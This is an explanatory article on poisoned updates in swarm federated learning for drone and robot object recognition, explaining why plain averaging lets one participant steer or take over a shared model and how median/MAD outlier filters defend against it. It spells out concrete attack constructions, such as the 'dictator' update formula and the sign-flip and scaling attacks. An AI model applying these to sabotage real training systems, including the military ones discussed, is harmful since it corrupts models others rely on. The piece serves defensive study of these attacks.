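# Poisoned gradients in swarm federated learning for object recognition, and how outlier detection removes them

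## How a swarm trains one object recogniser

In swarm federated learning, several devices train one machine-learning model together while each keeps its own training data. These devices, called participants, may be drones, ground robots or the computers of separate organisations. They exchange updates, which are long lists of numbers that describe how the model should change, but no raw images. Ordinary federated learning sends these updates to a central server, whereas a swarm has no permanent server. Sharing updates is useful for object recognition, where a model has to name the things in a picture, because a drone that has only flown over forest can end up with a model that also recognises harbours.

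Joint training is vulnerable because a bad update from one participant changes the model that all of them use. Engineers call an update poisoned if it damages the shared model, whether the cause is malice or a broken camera. A common defence is an outlier filter, which excludes updates that lie too far from the middle of the group.

### One training round

A neural network's output depends on its parameters, which number in the millions even for a small image model. We write θ for the full list. Training uses a loss, a single number that measures how wrong the model's answers are on a set of labelled images. The gradient of the loss gives the direction in which the loss rises for each parameter, and how steeply. Training moves each parameter a small step in the opposite direction.

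At the start of a round every participant holds the same θ. Participant k trains on its nₖ private images, usually for a fixed number of passes, and arrives at its own parameters θₖ. Its update is the difference, uₖ = θₖ − θ. It sends that difference, or θₖ itself, which carries the same information, and the images stay where they are. Then comes aggregation, the step that combines all the updates of the round into one change. The plain rule is a weighted average:

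θ′ = θ + Σₖ (nₖ / N) uₖ

Here N is the total number of images across all participants. Every participant receives the new parameters θ′, and the next round begins. Sherpa.ai's *Federated Learning for Object Detection* (2026), an experiment with four drone nodes by a vendor of federated-learning software, follows this cycle with a server doing the averaging. The average is weighted by nₖ because the weighted sum of the participants' losses equals the loss on all the images pooled together, which gives the swarm the same training objective as central training. The resulting model only approximates the centrally trained one, since participants take many steps on their own data between averaging rounds.

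Suppose one parameter starts at 0.500, and four drones have 400, 300, 200 and 100 images. Training changes the parameter by +0.02 on the first drone, +0.01 on the second, +0.03 on the third and −0.01 on the fourth. The average change, weighted by image count, is 0.008 + 0.003 + 0.006 − 0.001 = 0.016, so the shared value becomes 0.516. The swarm updates every other parameter the same way. If all K participants have the same number of images, each weight is 1/K and the weighted average is the ordinary mean.

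When each participant takes only a single training step of size η, its update is −η times its gradient, which is why papers use the terms "poisoned gradients" and "poisoned updates" almost interchangeably. The formula does not limit the size of uₖ, so one participant can shift the average a long way. The count nₖ is also vulnerable, because a participant normally reports it itself and nobody else can check it against the images.

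### Who does the averaging

In the most common arrangement, a central server receives all the updates, averages them and sends back the result. For drones, the server is typically a ground control station. This arrangement is simple to run, and the server is an obvious place for a filter because it can compare all the updates. However, training cannot continue without the server, and every participant must trust whoever runs it.

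Rivals, or hospitals under strict privacy law, may not agree on such a party. In *Swarm Learning for decentralized and confidential clinical machine learning*, Warnat-Herresthal, Schultze and colleagues (2021) replaced the fixed server with a leader that the members elect among themselves. A new member enrols through a program on a blockchain, a ledger that the members keep jointly and only authorised parties may write to. The new member then gets the current model and trains it locally until a set condition triggers synchronisation. The members exchange parameters, merge them and resume training. *SwarmMAP* later used the same software to classify cells at three institutions. It synchronised after a fixed number of training batches and weighted each institution by the size of its dataset.

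*Privacy-preserving decentralized learning methods for biomedical applications* describes this design as a network in which every member connects to every other and there is no central server. *Federated Analysis for Privacy-Preserving Data Sharing* instead counts the leader as a central server whose role passes from member to member, and expects each member to hold it at some point. The second description is more useful for understanding poisoning. During its turn, the leader has the same set of updates that a server would have, so the arithmetic of averaging and filtering from server experiments still applies. However, it is no longer safe to assume that the averaging machine is honest, because a leader may itself be the attacker.

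A third arrangement has no leader. Each robot exchanges parameters only with neighbours in radio range, then replaces its own with a weighted average of theirs and its own. The robots still hold slightly different models after one exchange, and what a robot at one edge of the swarm has learned takes several rounds to pass from neighbour to neighbour to the far edge. This arrangement suits robots that move and lose contact. However, a robot may have only three or four models to compare where a server would have thirty, which makes it harder for the swarm to agree on which models are outliers.

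Swarm Learning has performed well among honest members. Warnat-Herresthal and colleagues tested it in simulations on blood samples and 95,831 chest X-rays, with disease cases spread unevenly across the nodes, and the merged model outperformed every node's own model. The blockchain mechanism they describe controls who may join and who may execute transactions, which is narrower than the robust protection against dishonest participants they credit it with. A member whose machine is compromised after joining keeps its authorisation and can still submit updates like any other member.

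### Labels, boxes and terrain

"Object recognition" covers two tasks, and results for one do not directly apply to the other. In image classification, the model gives one label to a whole picture, and its performance is measured by accuracy, the share of pictures it labels correctly. The chest X-ray test was similar to this task because its model assigned findings to whole images.

In object detection, the model has to find an unknown number of objects in one frame and return a label and a box for each. Its loss adds a term for wrong labels to a term for misplaced boxes, so a poisoned update can damage either labelling or box placement. The overlap between a predicted box and the true one is measured by intersection over union, which is the area they share divided by the total area they cover. A prediction counts as correct if the label is right and the overlap reaches a threshold. Ranking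 the predictions by confidence then gives a curve of precision (the fraction of reported objects that are real) against recall (the fraction of real objects that are reported). The area under this curve is the average precision for one class, and the mean over all classes is the mean average precision, or mAP.

The overlap threshold strongly affects the score. Suppose a vehicle fills a square of 10 by 10 pixels and the model draws a box of the right size 3 pixels too far to the left. The two boxes share 70 pixels and together cover 130, an overlap of 0.54. The predicted box passes at a threshold of 0.50, which is used for mAP@0.50, but fails at 0.55 and above. The other common metric, mAP@0.50:0.95, averages over ten thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95, and this box would pass only the first. Objects seen from the air are often this small. A ten-point loss of accuracy in a classifier is therefore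 not equivalent to a ten-point loss of mAP in a detector, and readers need to know which task each experiment used before comparing results.

The participants' data also affect how closely their honest updates agree. Data are even when each participant's images are, in effect, a random draw from the same pool. Honest updates then differ only by chance and lie close together. Drones in a real group rarely have even data. One flies over a port and sees ships and cranes, another flies over farmland in fog, and a third flies at twice the altitude, so every truck appears half the size. Their data are uneven (called non-IID in technical papers, for "not independent and identically distributed"), and their honest updates point in different directions because each model is learning from images unlike those the others have seen.

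Averaging can handle a fair amount of unevenness in the data. In the leukaemia tests of Warnat-Herresthal and colleagues, where cases and controls were unevenly spread, a model trained on all the data in one place did only slightly better than the merged model. However, Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues (2025) conclude in *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning*, a survey of more than 200 papers, that uneven data undermine robust aggregation and make poisoning easier, since an attacker can exploit skewed local updates. An honest drone over the port can send an update that is far from the rest, so distance alone is poor evidence that an update is poisoned.

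### Who could send a poisoned update

In the simplest case, the fault is accidental. A drone with a cracked lens or a miscalibrated sensor trains correctly on bad images and sends what it learned. A captured robot is worse, because the captor can choose what it sends. A partner organisation that joined with proper credentials can also send whatever it chooses, and may have its own reasons to spoil or steer the model. Computer scientists call all of these participants Byzantine, meaning that they may send anything and the others cannot rely on them to follow the rules.

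An attacker can mislabel its own pictures, for example by marking tanks as lorries, and then train as usual, or it can skip training and write the update by hand. It may want the model to fail everywhere, or it may want a backdoor, which is a fault that appears only on inputs with a chosen feature, such as vehicles with a certain painted mark. Accuracy on ordinary inputs stays normal, so the fault goes unnoticed.

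Like every participant, the attacker has the training software on board and receives the shared model each round. Under plain averaging, it can subtract its own contribution from the change between the old model θ and the new model θ′, which leaves the combined update of everyone else. An elected leader also sees the individual updates during its turn. In the neighbour arrangement, a robot sees its neighbours' models in every exchange. The attacker does not normally see the other participants' images.

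No one else sees the attacker's images, which makes the problem hard. The server could check a suspicious update by repeating the training on the drone's images, but federated learning is designed to avoid sharing them, and sharing them is often impossible. Defence Blog's *Sweden and France make AI that learns itself in combat* (June 2026) gives the military reasons: operational footage may be classified, links at the front have too little bandwidth to carry it, and it would be valuable to an adversary if transmitted. The rest of the swarm receives only a list of numbers. An honest drone over unusual terrain and an attacker both send such a list, so a defender has to judge it by comparing it with those from the rest of the group or by testing the resulting model on images the defender already has.

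### From simulations to the field

The closest thing to a drone swarm training an object detector is a simulated system. *Exploring the Robustness* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes this system, designed for clusters of drones that may lose members to fire, jamming or ground-to-air attack. The drones form groups, each group averages its own models, and a cluster server averages across groups. Drones act as the servers, and the system periodically reselects them by "reputation". A drone's reputation measures how much its loss would harm the mission, based on factors including its battery charge and how similar its data are to the other drones' data. Reputation does not measure honesty, and Li and colleagues assume that every drone is trustworthy. They also let drones in the same group copy each other's images as a backup, which ordinary federated learning forbids.

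Sherpa.ai's experiment is more recent (July 2026) and closer to current detectors, though it relies on a server. The company divided a public set of drone images, with seven classes of military object, unevenly among four nodes and compared three ways of training. For the best small model, joint training raised mAP@0.50 by 52.89% and mAP@0.50:0.95 by 67.80% over single-drone training. These are relative gains, so a score of 0.40 would become roughly 0.61 with the first. Sherpa.ai sells the platform it tested, and it measured how much accuracy joint training recovers without involving attackers. Still, gains of this size explain why someone would accept the risk of letting other machines' updates into a model.

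*Synthetic and federated training* (Thomas, 31 July 2026) reports that militaries are increasingly considering real-time battlefield learning for drones. The company mentioned most often is Scaleout Systems, a spin-off of Uppsala University. NATO's innovation accelerator selected it in February 2025, according to *Uppsala innovation in cyber security to help NATO* (Uppsala University, 2025). The company's accelerator project adapts models to drones, pilots' tablets and command posts. Under the plan described in the French news article *Une startup soutenue par l'OTAN développe des modèles d'IA légers*, drones and tablets send selected updates to a computer at platoon or company headquarters, which retrains the model and distributes it when a link is available.

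Scaleout has so far demonstrated a smaller system. In a demonstration for the Swedish Air Force, two ground nodes worked under a control system in the cloud. The operators degraded and then cut the link to one node, which kept recognising objects offline and sent its backlog when it reconnected. Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano*, from September 2026, notes that the company's demonstrations precede any NATO procurement order or combat deployment. Scaleout's chief executive, Andreas Hellander, told TechRadar in *Resilience comes from designing for disconnection, not assuming more connectivity* that small drones typically only run a model in flight, while retraining and approval happen on the ground, and that onboard learning exists in research. The participants in a near-term system would therefore be a handful of ground stations with human approval,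 which would be easier to defend than thirty drones averaging their updates in flight.

Other forces still gather or share the training data itself. The US Army trains its target recogniser for drones on imagery collected from a range of environments, according to ExecutiveGov's *Army C5ISR Center Tests Aided Target Recognition for Drones*. The British Army's *Strength in swarms* describes an allied experiment that was partly about sharing training data between countries.

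IEEE AESS, the aerospace and electronic systems society of the engineering association IEEE, invited proposals by 22 May 2026 on five problems in avionics security, including federated learning that withstands poisoned and malicious updates. It planned to fund up to four projects across all five problems, at no more than $25,000 each, with results due on 22 October 2026. The accompanying paper lists compromised drones as possible senders of poisoned updates and backdoors. However, its test framework has a central server, which combines the drones' updates by federated averaging, and its models are built to detect anomalies in navigation and radio data, such as faked GPS signals, rather than to recognise objects in images.

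## What one far-out gradient does to an averaged model

Averaging gives each participant's update a fixed weight, however large the update is. Suppose n participants have equally many images, and let σ be the standard deviation of their honest updates to a single parameter. If one participant instead sends a value kσ away from its honest one, the average shifts by kσ/n. This shift grows in proportion to k and has no upper limit.

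Suppose the honest mean across ten participants is 0.2σ, so the swarm should raise the parameter by that amount. One participant sends a value kσ lower than its honest value of 0.2σ, which changes the average to 0.2σ − kσ/10. With k = 1, the swarm takes half the correct step. With k = 2, the parameter does not move. For any larger k the sign reverses, and all ten participants adopt a change in the wrong direction. At k = 50 the average is −4.8σ, which is 24 times as large as the correct step.

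Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved the stronger result that a single participant can force any outcome under any rule that multiplies each update by a fixed non-zero weight and adds up the results. For the ordinary mean, the attacker multiplies the result it wants by n and subtracts everyone else's updates. To move the ten participants above by −0.2σ, it sends 10 × (−0.2σ) − 9 × 0.2σ = −3.8σ, which is the case k = 4. The same calculation works on millions of parameters at once, so the attacker can choose the entire next model. Weighting by image count does not help, because those weights are also fixed and non-zero. Giving the attacker a weight of zero would help, but the swarm would first have to know who the attacker is.

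The proof assumes an attacker that sees everyone else's updates before sending its own. An elected leader in a swarm can do this, but an ordinary member usually cannot. But an attacker that only wants to damage the model can do so without knowing anything about the other updates, by sending any very large number.

Plain averaging is still the normal choice in practice. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists 14 federated-learning platforms from industry and universities, only three of which include a rule designed to withstand poisoned updates.

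### Why a few σ are enough

A value 2σ below the mean is not very unusual. If honest updates follow a normal distribution, about one in 44 is at least that low, so with ten honest participants, roughly a fifth of all parameters have at least one such value. A value that low can cancel the swarm's step only because the step is so small compared with the spread.

This is common in training because each participant estimates the gradient from a limited sample of images, so their estimates differ. The true gradient also shrinks as the model approaches a minimum of the loss, while much of the variation between samples remains. *Dynamic backup workers for parallel machine learning* (2020) tracked both quantities. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the gradients from 16 machines had negligible variance compared with the squared length of the true gradient for the first 38 steps, after which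 the true gradient shrank towards zero. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes of animals and vehicles, the variance was larger relative to the squared length. A deviation of a few σ may therefore do little harm early in training and still reverse later steps.

Larger samples reduce the problem. Blanchard and colleagues note that σ is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of images in the sample, so four times as many images halve it. This only reduces the spread that comes from sampling, not from uneven data.

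With many parameters, an average that points more than 90 degrees away from the true gradient is the equivalent of a reversed sign. *Fast Machine Learning with Byzantine Workers and Servers* (2019) explains that purely statistical defences can keep the average within 90 degrees only if the variance among honest workers' gradients is low relative to the true gradient's length. The more attackers there are, the lower that variance must be.

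Repetition makes a modest deviation much more harmful. In the ten-participant example, chance gives the honest average an error of about σ/√10, or 0.32σ, each round. This is larger than the signal of 0.2σ, so the honest swarm would move this parameter the wrong way in about a quarter of rounds. Training still works because chance errors mostly cancel. Over 100 rounds, the signal adds up to 20σ, while the accumulated error is only about 3σ. An attacker with k = 3 contributes −0.3σ every round, which adds up to −30σ without canceling, so the parameter ends up about 10σ on the wrong side of where it started.

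That calculation holds the honest signal constant, which is too pessimistic over a long run. Honest participants compute each new gradient from the displaced model, so they pull it back harder as it moves away from the minimum. In the simplest case, the drift stops when their mean pull reaches kσ/n, here 0.3σ. The model then stays there as long as the attacker keeps pushing, even though the honest participants still see a clear way to improve it. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (2020) makes the same point about defended systems, where an attacker can coordinate its updates across many rounds and move the parameters a long way even if a rule limits what it can do in any one round.

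### Crude attacks and mislabelled images

The simplest way to make a bad update is a sign flip, in which the attacker trains honestly and then multiplies every number in its update by −1. If ten participants would all have sent the same update u, but one flips its sign, the average is 0.8u. The swarm still moves in the right direction, but takes a step one-fifth smaller. To reverse the average, the attacker must also enlarge the flipped update more than ninefold.

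An attacker can also enlarge its update without reversing it. If one participant in ten multiplies its update by five, the average rises to 1.4u, so the swarm may overshoot. That participant's share of the total also rises from 10% to 36%, which pulls the model towards whatever is in its images.

An attacker can send random numbers without training a model. *SecureAFL* (2026), which tests a defence for federated learning, uses an attack that draws each number in the update from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 200. Averaged over ten participants, this adds an error of about 20 to every parameter. In the earlier four-drone example, the whole swarm moved a parameter by only 0.016, so one round of this attack would leave nothing useful in the model, though the attack is also very easy to spot.

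Mislabelled images work differently because the attacker runs the normal training procedure on bad data. The label flip in *SecureAFL* replaces class y with z − 1 − y, where z is the number of classes and numbering starts at zero, so with ten classes 0 becomes 9 and 3 becomes 6. The resulting update may look ordinary, and the formula for a classifier's last layer in *Federated Art Chase* (Perifanis and Pavlidis, 2026) shows why. Each image contributes its features multiplied by p − 1 for the class on its label and by p for every other class, where p is the probability the model assigns to that class. Since p lies between 0 and 1, the multiplier lies between −1 and 1 whatever the label is. A wrong label can change the direction of the contribution and make it larger than usual, especially when the model is confident, but not arbitrarily large.

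Perifanis and Pavlidis trained a recogniser of hand-drawn sketches with ten clients and a central server. Relabelling one class as another had a real effect only when the attackers relabelled most of that class's images. A backdoor triggered by a small pattern of pixels worked on 21.9% of the images carrying the pattern when three of the ten clients were poisoned, and on only 54.7% when all ten were. Accuracy on clean images fell by at most 0.8 percentage points. The setting favoured the defender, because the model was already about 97.7% accurate before joint training began and the clients could change only its last layer, which holds 1.32% of the parameters.

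Bad labels and altered updates also differ in theory. *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (2024) proves that when participants' data are uneven enough, the plain average is order-optimal against mislabelling, meaning that no other rule can reduce the error by more than a constant factor. In the paper's experiments, more elaborate rules did not always beat the average. *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (2025) concludes that arbitrary updates harm a model's performance on new data more than poisoned training data do. Blanchard's argument against averaging therefore applies fully only when the attacker can write the update itself.

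Mislabelling can still do serious damage. In *Resilient Federated Chain* (2026), a label-flip attack in a one-client scenario reduced the plain average's accuracy to about 46% on CelebA-S, a set of face photographs. The damage depends heavily on the task and on how many images the attacker contributes.

### Measurements with one attacker

In *Attack Strategies and Robustness Certification in Decentralized FMTL Systems*, a master's thesis at the University of Zurich, Wang (2025) tested these attacks without a central server. Six clients trained on CIFAR-10 for 15 rounds. Three learned to recognise the six animal classes, and the other three learned the four vehicle classes. One client in the animal group was the attacker. Within each group, the clients averaged the layers that extract visual features but kept their own final layers. A separate rule then reconciled the two groups.

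The table gives the relative change in F1, a score that combines precision and recall, for the animal group.

| Attack by one client | Attacker's own model | Its two honest peers |
|---|---|---|
| Random wrong labels | −93.2% | +2.1% and −1.5% |
| Reversed sign | −13.5% | −9.3% and −8.6% |
| Update enlarged fivefold | −77.0% | −6.0% and −7.0% |

Random labels ruined the attacker's own model but barely affected the others, while the altered updates also harmed the honest peers. The vehicle group changed little in all three cases. Wang repeated the experiment with face photographs, and the honest peers lost an average of 12.2% of their F1 when the attacker enlarged the update and 7.7% when the attacker reversed it.

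A drop of 6% or 7% in this experiment is not strong evidence by itself. Under another attack in the same thesis, the honest peers' F1 rose by 4.9% on average, so the scores vary for reasons other than damage. The consistent fall across both peers and both datasets is more convincing than any single figure.

The damage is also milder than simple averaging would suggest. Averaging one reversed update with two honest ones leaves only a third of the honest step. But the honest clients in Wang's system kept their own final layers, and each client trained for two passes over its own data in every round, and once more after the last exchange, before the test. This local training gave the honest clients a chance to repair the damage. A swarm that deploys the shared model directly would not have this chance to recover.

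Larger factors stopped training altogether. When the attacker multiplied its update by eight, training collapsed in round 9. With a factor of ten, it failed in round 6 because the model's parameters had turned into invalid numbers. Wang counts this as a form of resistance because training halted instead of spreading corrupt updates. But the halt also leaves the swarm without a working recogniser, which is what a saboteur would want.

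A more deliberate attacker can take the model over. Alipour and Mohammadi Amiri (2025), in *Power to the Clients*, describe a "dictator" client that erases everyone else's contribution and keeps its own. Their dictator does not need to see the other updates, which removes the most generous assumption in Blanchard's proof. It keeps a private model φ, trained as if it were the only participant, and compares it with the shared model θ at the start of each round. In their system the server adds up the gradients and multiplies the sum by a learning rate η. The difference (φ − θ)/η is therefore exactly what the other clients contributed in the previous round, and the dictator sends

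M = g(φ) − (φ − θ)/η

where g(φ) is its own gradient, computed on the private model. The second term cancels the others' previous contribution. Only their latest round survives, and the dictator cancels that one in the next round. If the dictator doesn't know η, it can send one enormous number, see how far the shared model moves and divide.

Alipour and Mohammadi Amiri tested this with five clients, each holding two of the ten classes, and repeated every run with five random seeds. When all the clients were honest, the CIFAR-10 model scored between 12.51% and 52.59% on the different clients' data. With one dictator, it scored between 65.19% and 77.06% on the dictator's data and 0.00% on every other client's, whichever client was the dictator. The results on MNIST followed the same pattern, and the attack still worked there when one randomly chosen client dropped out of each round.

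Random guessing among ten classes would be right about 10% of the time. A score of zero means that the model had learned to give only the dictator's two labels, so the attack had replaced the shared model rather than just scrambling it. But even without the attack, the CIFAR-10 model averaged only about 32%, partly because the data were split so unevenly. The experiment is therefore much better evidence that one client can control a sum of updates than of how much accuracy a good recogniser would lose.

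The dictator's update also stands out because it has to contain the negative of everything the other clients sent in the previous round, so it grows with the number of clients. When the server capped the length of each update, a single dictator failed, but two working together still kept MNIST accuracy on the other three clients' data at 10.62% or below.

### Ten drones and ten thousand phones

Much of the research on poisoning concerns phones, where a server may choose a small random group from a very large population each round. Chen and colleagues argue that many experiments exaggerate the danger in this setting because they assume that attackers make up 20% to 50% of participants and appear in every round. In their example, ten of 100 clients take part in each round. An attacker would need to compromise at least 71 clients to have a 99% chance of controlling at least four in a round.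 A single compromised client has a one in 100,000 chance of being selected in all of five given rounds, which makes it hard to push the model repeatedly in the same direction.

A small swarm offers much less of this protection. If all ten drones in a swarm take part in every round, a captured drone can push the model in the same direction each time. An attacker would need to capture only two of them to control 20% of the swarm, a share that Chen and colleagues consider unrealistic for phones.

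An attacker's update must also be more extreme in a larger group. To reverse an honest signal of 0.2σ, a single attacker needs k to exceed 0.2n. Among 1,000 phones, that means a deviation of more than 200σ. Plain averaging would still accept it, so a large group is not safe without a check, but even a very loose check would catch it. Among ten drones, any deviation beyond 2σ is enough. When a robot averages its own model with those of three neighbours, n = 4, and one neighbour can reverse the signal with a deviation of just over 0.8σ, which honest robots often produce.

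## The case for rejecting updates far from the median

An outlier filter limits the size of an update, which plain averaging does not. To influence the model, an attacker must then send an update close to those of honest participants. This rules out updates made of huge random numbers and makes it much harder to take over the whole model in one round.

The filter also needs only the updates themselves. Operators don't have to know in advance how many attackers there are, or whether an unusual update comes from a captured drone or one with a cracked lens. When the filter rejects no updates in a round, the result is the plain average, so filtering does not harm an honest swarm's model in that round.

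### How the filter works

One round of filtering has six steps:

1. Collect the updates from all n participants. A central server or an elected leader can do this. Without either, each robot collects the models of its neighbours.
2. Reduce each update, which may contain millions of numbers, to a single score.
3. If the design uses clustering, group similar updates and decide which groups to compare or keep.
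4. Compute the median of the scores and their median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median of the distances from the median.
5. Subtract the median from each score and divide by 1.4826 times the MAD. The result is the robust z-score. Reject every update whose robust z-score exceeds a threshold, often between 2 and 3.5.
6. Average the remaining updates and apply the result to the shared model.

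*TinyGuard* (2026) describes a filter very similar to this one. It condenses each gradient into a short "fingerprint" of summary statistics and scores each participant by how far its fingerprint is from the median fingerprint. It then scales the scores by their median and MAD, and averages the gradients of participants whose scaled scores are below the threshold.

The choice of score in step 2 determines which attacks the filter can catch. The simplest score is the update's length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Another is the angle between the update and a reference, usually expressed as a cosine, which is 1 for the same direction and −1 for the opposite one. The third is the distance from the coordinate-wise median, a list that holds the median of all participants' values for each parameter. With only two parameters and a coordinate-wise median of (3, 4), the scores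 are:

| Update | Length | Cosine | Distance from the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical honest update (3, 4) | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Reversed sign (−3, −4) | 5 | −1 | 10 |
| Enlarged fivefold (15, 20) | 25 | 1 | 20 |

Distance from the median catches both the reversed update and the enlarged one, while length misses the first and the cosine misses the second. *Cross-Attack Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026) uses the square of this distance as its score. The filter in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Machine Learning through Adaptive Model Averaging* (2019) measures how similar each update is to the aggregated model and keeps a statistical estimate of each participant's quality. According to the survey *Challenges and Approaches for Mitigating Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* (2021), this filter measures similarity by the cosine, with a cutoff that depends on the median and average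 of all the cosines.

Measuring distance also helps reveal small deviations, because they add up across parameters. Suppose a model has a million parameters, and honest updates vary independently in each one with spread σ. An honest update then lies about 1,000σ from the true centre, and honest distances vary by only about 0.7σ. If an attacker takes an ordinary honest update and adds 0.1σ to every parameter, the change is too small to notice in any single parameter, but the update's distance rises to about 1,005σ, some seven standard deviations above the honest average. Real updates are much less regular, because participants have different images and different numbers of them. A careful attacker can also replace the random variation with a coordinated shift of the same total size, about 1,000σ, which a distance score alone cannot detect.

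Clustering is useful when honest updates fall into more than one group. If seven drones fly over forest and three over a port, the median will lie among the forest updates, and the port updates may all look like outliers. Comparing each update with its own group solves this, but the filter then needs a rule for deciding which groups to trust. Isik-Polat, Polat and Kocyigit (2021), in *ARFED*, describe two opposite rules from earlier work. Sattler and colleagues cluster updates by angle and treat the largest cluster as honest. FoolsGold reduces the influence of participants whose updates are too similar, because attackers with a shared goal send more similar updates than honest participants with uneven data. If all ten drones were honest, the largest-cluster rule would drop the three over the port, and FoolsGold would penalise the seven over the forest.

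Step 6 also needs care because the weights in the average are self-reported image counts. If nine honest drones report 100 images each, and an attacker whose update passes the filter claims 9,100, the attacker gets 91% of the weight. A filter that checks only the updates doesn't prevent this, so the swarm also has to cap the counts or weight every drone equally.

### Why the mean and standard deviation fail

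The usual test for an outlier is the ordinary z-score, the distance from the mean divided by the standard deviation. A common rule rejects anything more than three standard deviations from the mean, because only about 0.3% of a normal distribution lies that far out, but in a small swarm this rule can never reject an update.

The reason is that the outlier is part of the sample that produces the mean and standard deviation. Take n − 1 identical honest values and one outlier at distance D from them. The mean moves D/n towards the outlier, which leaves the outlier D(n − 1)/n away from it. The sample standard deviation works out as D/√n. Dividing one by the other gives

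z = (n − 1)/√n

and D cancels. The outlier gets the same z-score whether it is slightly or enormously wrong. Iglewicz and Hoaglin (1993), in *How to Detect and Handle Outliers*, a handbook for quality-control engineers, credit Shiffler with the proof that no value in any sample of n can exceed this figure. For n = 10 it is 2.85. It first passes 3 at n = 11, where it is 3.02.

Suppose ten participants have these scores:

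0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.1, 1.2, 6.0

The 6.0 is easy to spot in the list, but a three-deviation rule doesn't reject it. The mean is 1.5 and the standard deviation is 1.585, so its z-score is (6.0 − 1.5)/1.585 = 2.84. If the last participant had a score of 600, its z-score would rise only to 2.85. The nine honest values alone have a standard deviation of about 0.12, so the one outlier has inflated the estimated spread about 13-fold.

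Replacing only the mean with the median does not solve the problem, because attackers still affect the standard deviation. If all but one of n participants send the same honest value, the median stays at that value. An outlier at distance D makes the standard deviation D/√n, so it lies √n standard deviations from the median, however large D is. For ten participants that is 3.16, so a three-deviation rule would just catch it. *Achieving Byzantine-Resilient Federated Learning via Layer-Adaptive Sparsified Model Aggregation* (2024) uses this combination of median and standard deviation to filter updates by size and direction in each layer. Its reason for standardising is sound, since typical sizes vary so much between layers that fixed limits would need separate tuning for each one.

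A lower threshold helps against a single attacker. Grubbs' test adjusts the threshold to the sample size. For ten values at the usual 5% level, the threshold is about 2.29, low enough to reject the 6.0. NIST's *Grubbs' Test for Outliers*, a page in the US standards agency's statistics handbook, explains that the test is for one outlier in roughly normal data and recommends other tests if there may be more than one.

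Two attackers can hide each other from a test based on ordinary z-scores. Iglewicz and Hoaglin give an example with eight values between 2.1 and 2.6 and two others, 8.2 and 8.3. The z-scores of these two are only 1.87 and 1.91, because each inflates the standard deviation used to judge the other. The effect grows with the number of attackers. The next table assumes ten participants, where all the honest ones have the same score and all the attackers share a different one. Its figures are the same however far apart those two scores are.

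| Attackers among ten | Ordinary z-score of each | Standard deviations from the median |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.85 | 3.16 |
| 2 | 1.90 | 2.37 |
| 3 | 1.45 | 2.07 |
| 4 | 1.16 | 1.94 |

A three-deviation rule measured from the median therefore fails once a second attacker joins. Lowering the threshold to one deviation would catch all four attackers. But if honest participants' scores were normally distributed and the rule rejected only high scores, it would also reject about one honest participant in six in a round with no attack.

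### Median, MAD and the robust z-score

The filter needs a measure of spread that a few extreme values cannot inflate, such as the MAD. In the ten-value example, the median is 1.0, and the distances from it, in order, are 0, 0, 0, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 5.0. The MAD is the median of those distances, 0.1.

The factor 1.4826 converts the MAD into an estimate of the standard deviation. Half the values in a normal distribution lie within 0.6745σ of the centre, so the MAD is about 0.6745σ, and 1/0.6745 is 1.4826. The estimated spread in the example is 0.148, close to the 0.12 of the honest values alone. The robust z-score of the outlier is

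(6.0 − 1.0)/(1.4826 × 0.1) ≈ 34

and the filter rejects it. The most distant honest scores, 0.8 and 1.2, have robust z-scores of −1.35 and 1.35, so they stay. If the outlier were 600, its robust z-score would be about 4,000. The MAD also exposes the pair that hid each other in the example from Iglewicz and Hoaglin, where 8.2 and 8.3 receive robust scores of 25.86 and 26.31.

Iglewicz and Hoaglin recommend a threshold of 3.5. In their simulations with ten normally distributed values, a threshold of 3.41 caused false alarms in 10% of cases, and reducing this to 5% required a threshold of 4.19. They designed the score to mark values for further investigation, and they warn that discarding data requires great care. A swarm that cannot see the images has little to investigate, so it rejects updates based on the score alone and will sometimes remove honest participants.

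The filter calculates robust z-scores from the median and MAD of each round's updates, so its limit adjusts as the updates change in size. Updates typically shrink as the model improves, so a fixed limit that allowed honest updates in round 1 might allow an attacker to dominate round 100.

The MAD has a weakness in small groups. If more than half the scores are exactly equal, the MAD is zero, and any participant with a slightly different score gets an infinite robust z-score. Nearly equal scores cause almost the same problem. *Cross-Attack Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* prevents this by setting a minimum scale, a fixed fraction of the median score. It also reduces the weight of suspicious updates instead of excluding them, so an honest participant with a borderline score can still contribute.

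### Why the filter breaks down at one half

A statistic's breakdown point is the largest share of values that can be replaced with arbitrary numbers without making it possible to push the statistic to infinity. The mean and the standard deviation have a breakdown point of zero. For the median, Iglewicz and Hoaglin give 50(1 − 1/n)% for an odd number of values and 50(1 − 2/n)% for an even number. The MAD's breakdown point is also about 50%. A group of ten participants can therefore tolerate four attackers, and a robot that compares its own model with those of three neighbours can tolerate one.

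The filter still works with four attackers in ten, though less precisely. Suppose the six honest scores are 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, and the four attackers each score 6.0. The median rises to 1.15 and the MAD to 0.3. The attackers' robust z-score is about 11, so the filter rejects all four. But it would now accept any score up to about 2.7, compared with about 1.5 when there was one attacker.

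With a fifth attacker, the filter rejects nobody. If the honest scores are 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, the median is 3.6, halfway between the two groups, the MAD is 2.4, and every robust z-score is below 1 in absolute value. With six attackers, the median is 6.0 and the four honest participants become the outliers.

No rule that uses only the updates can, in general, tolerate attackers making up half or more of the participants. If half the participants send one value and half send another, the list of values is the same whichever half is honest. The rule returns the same answer in both cases, so it must be wrong in at least one. Tolerating that many attackers requires other information, such as a set of trusted test images.

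If attackers send fewer than half of the values, the median lies within the range of the honest values, as Blanchard and colleagues state. Attackers can still influence where in that range it falls. *Secure and Private Federated Learning* (2025) claims that the median comes from an honest participant if attackers send no more than half of the updates, but this is too strong. If two honest participants send 0 and 2, and an attacker sends 1, the median is the attacker's value.

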